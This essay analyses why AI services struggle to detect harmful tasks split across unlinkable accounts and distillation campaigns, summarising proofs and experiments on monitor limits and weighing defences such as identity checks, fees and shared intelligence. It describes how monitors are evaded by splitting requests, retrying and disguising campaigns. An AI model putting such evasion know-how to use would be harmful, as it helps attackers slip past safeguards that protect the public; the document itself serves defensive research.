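No combination rule can catch an attack if its parts arrive through accounts the service can't link and harmless users ask for the same parts in the same way. Such an attack leaves the same record as ordinary use. The only difference is that somebody puts the answers together, which the service can't observe. To catch the attack, the service needs evidence from outside the record or some control over what people do with the answers, and both have drawbacks.

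### Two worlds with the same record

Sun and colleagues, at Johns Hopkins University, turn the first section's example of the three accounts into a general limit. They imagine a defender with unlimited computing power, every past request, every link between accounts that the service has established and exact knowledge of what each request provides. The defender lacks only the knowledge of who shares answers with whom. The proof has three steps:

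1. Take a record in which separate accounts obtain every part of a harmful task. In one world a single person collects the answers, and in the other each answer goes to a different stranger.
2. The defender receives the same first request in both worlds, so it makes the same decision. What it receives next is therefore also the same, and so on to the end. If the defender makes random choices, they have the same probabilities in both worlds.
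3. If the defender lets all the parts through, one world ends with a completed harmful task and the other doesn't.

More processing doesn't help, because anything a service calculates from the same record will come out the same in both worlds. This applies whether the service summarises the traffic with a language model, studies the protected model's internal activity, checks draft answers or retrains the model on past requests. A better model may recognise more accurately what a request provides, but the imaginary defender already knows that perfectly.

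The proof applies only when the record fits both worlds. Real attackers often leave traces, such as a shared payment card, and then the linking methods described earlier can work.

### The price of blocking in the dark

A service that can't identify the attacker can still stop some attacks by refusing harmless users too. Suppose a harmful task needs three parts. In one week, 40 harmless users ask for the first part, 25 for the second and 10 for the third, and an attacker asks for each part once. The service can stop the attack by refusing any one part to everyone, and refusing the third turns away the fewest harmless users.

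If the service refuses all eleven requests for the third part, the attack fails and ten harmless users get no answer. If the service can tolerate only two wrongful refusals a week on average, it can refuse all eleven in one week out of five, chosen at random. The attack then succeeds 80% of the time. No rule does better, because nothing distinguishes the attacker's request from the other ten, so any rule must refuse the harmless requests, on average, with the same probability as the attacker's.

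In general, if each part gets one attempt,

lowest attack success = 1 − B ÷ D

Here B is the expected number of harmless requests the service refuses, and D is the number it would have to refuse for full protection. If B is larger than D, the result is zero. In the example D is 10, so five wrongful refusals bring attack success down to 50%.

D grows with the number of tasks the service protects. Adding a task whose least requested part attracts 30 harmless requests raises D to 40, and two wrongful refusals then reduce the success rate of the best attack only to 95%. A service could instead use its refusals on the first task and leave the second undefended.

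The formula also shows which tasks can be protected while turning away few harmless users. If no harmless user ever asks for one of the parts, refusing that part turns none of them away. If several harmful tasks need the same part, one refusal can stop more than one attack, so fewer harmless users are turned away for each task protected.

### Returning customers and repeated attempts

Now suppose the ten harmless requests for the third part all come from one company with a single account, while the attacker uses a new account. The service can refuse each new account's first request for that part. This stops the attack and wrongly refuses only one of the company's requests instead of all ten.

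The difference was just as large in Sun and colleagues' data. Full protection meant refusing 0.80% of the harmless requests for the same parts when harmless users came back through recognisable accounts, and 17.5% when every harmless user arrived through a new account.

This advantage shrinks if people can ask again after a refusal. To stop an attacker, the service then has to refuse every attempt. Harmless newcomers also try again, so each of them can be wrongly refused several times. With wrongful refusals capped at 1%, the lowest attack success rate in the favourable case rises from zero with one attempt to 37% with two and 92% with sixteen.

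Part of that rise occurs because the researchers count every repeated refusal. They also give a version that counts each harmless task once, and its result doesn't depend on how many times the person asks. An operator that cares about how many people it turns away, not how many refusals it issues, should use that version.

Real detectors don't refuse consistently, so an attacker's chance of success rises with each attempt. Suppose an attacker needs three parts, and each attempt at a part independently has a 20% chance of getting through. With one attempt per part, the attacker obtains all three 0.8% of the time. With ten attempts per part, the chance is 71%, and with twenty it is 97%. To prevent this, the service has to make at least one part impossible for anyone to obtain, including harmless users.

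The attacker also learns more from each attempt than the service does, because it sees at once whether a request got through, while the service never finds out whether a refusal stopped an attack or a harmless user. In simulations, automated attackers that learned only from whether their requests got through reached a median success rate of 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for attackers that didn't adapt.

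### Ninety-one tasks and ten policies

Sun and colleagues also tested working defences, using synthetic cybersecurity programming tasks that they ran only in a closed environment. Each task had to meet three conditions:

- Two commercial models refused the whole task.
- A local model with its safeguards removed couldn't complete the task alone.
- The protected service answered each part separately, and the answers worked when assembled.

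The final set has 91 tasks with 365 parts. For these parts, the researchers generated 11,393 matched benign requests, which ask for the same function in a harmless context. They ran the answers to confirm that each one provided the function.

A defence could wrongly refuse at most 1% of the matched requests and 0.5% of unrelated everyday requests. The ten policies consisted of no defence at all, eight working methods and a privileged one that knew exactly which part each request provided. The researchers tested them on 21 tasks similar to those used for tuning and on 23 from new families. The table shows four of the policies, with one attempt per part:

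| Policy | Similar tasks: attack success | Similar tasks: matched requests refused | New tasks: attack success | New tasks: matched requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Word-based classifier | 94.6% | 1.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Language model with a running summary | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Exact knowledge of the parts, one record for all accounts | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

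None of the ten policies stopped the attacks while staying within both caps. On the new tasks, every policy within the caps let at least 99% of attacks succeed. The running-summary monitor stopped nearly all of them, but only by refusing almost two thirds of the matched requests. Poorly placed thresholds were not the main problem, because even when the researchers chose new thresholds using the correct answers, 96.3% of attacks still succeeded in the best result within the 1% cap.

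The privileged policy shows most clearly that the missing information was who was working together. It had perfect information about what people asked for, yet it stopped every attack only when it kept one record for all accounts, which also made it treat the requests of unrelated strangers as a single plan. When it kept a separate record for each account, it refused nobody and so stopped no attacks.

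Five of eight scores separated requests for a part from everyday traffic with an AUROC of about 0.97 to 0.99. Several scores separated the original attack requests from the matched ones only about as well as chance, with an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.54, after the researchers removed a 162-character template that began every matched request. Before that, the template had made the separation look almost perfect.

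Two of the policies did work within the caps in a separate check, which was run to see whether the test could register a successful defence. Average attack success was 9% against one policy and zero against the other, but a single retry raised both to about 99%.

### How far the result reaches

The failure to separate attackers from harmless users results partly from the test's design. The researchers rotated which request counted as the attacker's so that no feature of its wording could identify it. The experiment therefore measures the downsides of protection when attackers are perfectly hidden, but it does not show that real attackers hide this well.

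The researchers also assigned requests to accounts themselves, because no public data set records who shares answers. They sampled 1,800 possible groupings between the two extremes. In one set of these groupings, a rule that refuses newcomers had a median attack success rate of 80% when wrongful refusals were capped at 1%. The middle 90% of results ranged from 36% to 91%. The rate on a real service could be anywhere in that range or outside it.

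In programming tasks, a computer can test whether the parts work. Even so, only 262 of the 491 tasks the researchers screened qualified, because in the others the answers failed or didn't fit together. The reported success rates leave out those failures. In fields where nobody can check a part by running it, attackers may fail more often and would have more trouble noticing a bad part.

Harm counts only when the attacker obtains every part. This understates the danger if four parts out of five are useful on their own, or if the attacker can find the fifth in a textbook. It overstates the danger if the attacker can't assemble the parts, though the researchers confirmed that their own answers fitted together.

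The working defences were weaker than a large company could build. The four that used a language model as a judge all relied on a 2-billion-parameter model that read only the first 400 characters of each request. Stronger models should recognise the parts better, and their thresholds might transfer better to new tasks, but the proof would still apply.

An operator might also reject the 1% cap. In one of the traffic mixes, matched requests made up only 0.061% of harmless traffic, so refusing a quarter of them would affect about one harmless request in 6,400. Sun and colleagues warn that this way of counting can understate the burden of a defence, since the refusals fall on a small group of programmers with ordinary needs. They are right, but the refusals might still be justified if the task were dangerous enough. The calculation covers only 23 tasks, though, and a service that protected thousands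 of tasks would refuse many more people.

### Copying a model through many accounts

Companies that run AI models face a large-scale version of this problem in *distillation*, the training of one model on another's answers. Distillation is common and often legitimate, but most providers forbid competitors from using it on their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax that collected over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic later reported disrupting campaigns by seven China-based laboratories.

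Payment and network data often link such accounts. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) asked what a provider can still learn from the questions alone if those links fail. He used WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and treated each scrambled network address as an account. He developed his detectors on about a million messages, then tested them unchanged on 17 later weeks of conversations.

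The detectors compare each account's topics with the previous month's traffic and look for accounts that depart from it together. Khilar added campaigns of 50 accounts, each sending no more messages than a typical user. These are the results for the most robust detector in the later weeks:

| Traffic | Share of tests that set off the detector |
|---|---|
| Campaign with questions from a maths data set | 100% |
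| Partly disguised campaign | 50–57% |
| Campaign designed to be the hardest to detect | 4% |
| Harmless team testing a model on maths from ten accounts | 100% |
| Ordinary traffic | 1.9% |

Detectors that assessed each account alone caught almost nothing in the development weeks, so comparing accounts helps. But the detector that compares accounts responds to any group with an unusual shared topic, so the harmless team triggered it every time. Khilar concludes that a monitor can catch a campaign only when no harmless group looks more unusual in the same week.

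Khilar gives a limit for campaigns that don't stand out. Suppose a harmless group sometimes behaves exactly as the campaign would. Then

highest detection rate = false alarm rate ÷ probability that such a group appears in a given week

If such a group appears in one week out of ten and the service accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, the service can catch at most 10% of campaigns. Sun and colleagues' formula gives the same trade-off for requests instead of weeks.

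A disguise that leaves a small but lasting difference delays detection but doesn't prevent it, because the evidence adds up over time, as in Wald's sequential test. With a 1% false alarm rate, the average number of weeks to detection is about 4.6 divided by the log likelihood ratio that a typical campaign week adds. If each week adds 0.5, detection takes about nine weeks.

Disguise also made copying less effective. Khilar trained a small model on the material each campaign would have collected. An undisguised campaign of 3,000 questions raised the model's score on school maths problems by 10.4 percentage points, while the best campaign that evaded every detector raised it by 4.4. This is weak evidence about serious copying because it comes from one very small model, one test of 400 problems and two training runs. Disguise did not measurably reduce the effect of copying in models that already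 had the skill.

The detection results also come from conditions that favour the defender. The 50 accounts made up 14% to 50% of each group examined, but they would be only 0.05% of a service with 100,000 accounts. At shares of 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns and kept false alarms low. The detectors also rely on past data that contains no campaign. When a campaign had grown gradually during the weeks used to set the threshold, the best detector's success fell from 98% to 32%.

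The hardest case may be a company that passes on its own customers' requests, as Anthropic says Moonshot did. Those requests come from real users with real purposes, so they may look exactly like ordinary traffic. Khilar did not simulate this case. Such a company might still be detectable, for example if it mixes several people's conversations in one account.

### Stronger identity checks

If each person must use a single verified identity, the service can add up that person's requests across accounts. Linking only some of the accounts may be enough to start with. When Khilar gave his method 30% of a campaign's accounts, it found nearly all the rest by comparing their topics. The test assumed the campaign's size was known and used the correct answers to choose thresholds, so a real investigation would find fewer.

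Identity checks exclude people without the right documents and discourage those with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as someone asking how to leave a violent partner. They also create a store of documents that could be stolen. Privacy-preserving credentials could let people prove that they hold only one account without giving their names, but a trusted body would have to issue them. Neither method can detect that three people with genuine identities have agreed to share their answers.

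### A cost for new accounts

A fee, a deposit or a waiting period makes it harder to split work across accounts or try again after a refusal. At $5 per account, an honest user pays $5 and someone who needs 1,000 accounts pays $5,000. The 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's report would have cost $120,000, which would stop most individuals but probably not an AI company. The charge is hardest on people with little money and those who want to ask only one question. A waiting period costs them no money, but it delays every honest newcomer and barely affects an attacker who plans ahead.

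### Authorisation for sensitive uses

A service can require proof of a legitimate role before it provides certain parts. Suppose eight of the ten harmless users who wanted the third part in the earlier example can prove that they need it for their work. If the service refuses everyone else, it wrongly refuses two harmless users, the same number that previously left attack success at 80%. The attack now always fails unless the attacker also gets authorisation or steals an authorised account.

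Requiring credentials burdens the other two, who might be a student and a hobbyist. Authorised users also have to wait for approval, and somebody has to check their documents. The requirement works best for narrow subjects with established professions. Many parts of a compound risk are ordinary pieces of knowledge or code, and a service that demanded credentials for all of them would become useless to most people.

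### Control over how outputs are executed

Sometimes the service can supervise the point where the parts come together. It might run a customer's code in a closed environment, limit which tools an AI agent can use, or check each payment against a written policy, as in Uchibeke's tests. The service can then judge what the assembled parts do without having to guess who will assemble them.

This method doesn't help with text or code that people copy and use elsewhere. Customers also lose freedom, because they have to work inside the provider's system, where the provider can watch what they do. Checks slow the work down, and a badly written rule can stop a legitimate program halfway through. It suits payments and agents much better than general questions.

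A provider can also experiment on its customers by slowing down a suspected group at random times and checking whether its work moves to other accounts. In Khilar's simulations, this test caught campaigns that moved their work in this way, but a harmless team that shared a work queue also triggered it in 82% to 98% of runs. The test would also take about twelve weeks and slow down innocent accounts in the suspected group.

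### Sharing signals between companies

If someone gets one part from each of three companies, each company has only a third of the record. Merging the records would bring the parts together, but the two-worlds proof also applies to the merged record. Sharing therefore helps most when it adds something that connects the accounts, such as a stolen card that two companies have seen, or a report of what someone did with the answers.

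Companies already exchange some of this information. Anthropic says it finds misuse partly through intelligence partners and public sources, and its September 2026 report mentions sharing intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the US government plans to give AI companies intelligence about copying campaigns, including their tactics. ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems* adds that the government wants to help companies coordinate. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on such campaigns. These efforts focus on large operations by companies, so they help little against one person with five accounts.

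Sharing also spreads mistakes. Suppose five companies each wrongly ban 0.1% of their users, independently of one another, and each automatically copies the others' bans. Someone who uses all five services has about a 0.5% chance of losing all of them, instead of a 0.1% chance of losing any particular one. The person may not know which company made the mistake or where to appeal. A company that receives a warning should therefore treat it as a reason to look at its own evidence, which takes staff time but keeps one company's error from becoming a ban everywhere. Customers also lose some privacy, because a company they never chose to deal with may learn that they were under suspicion.
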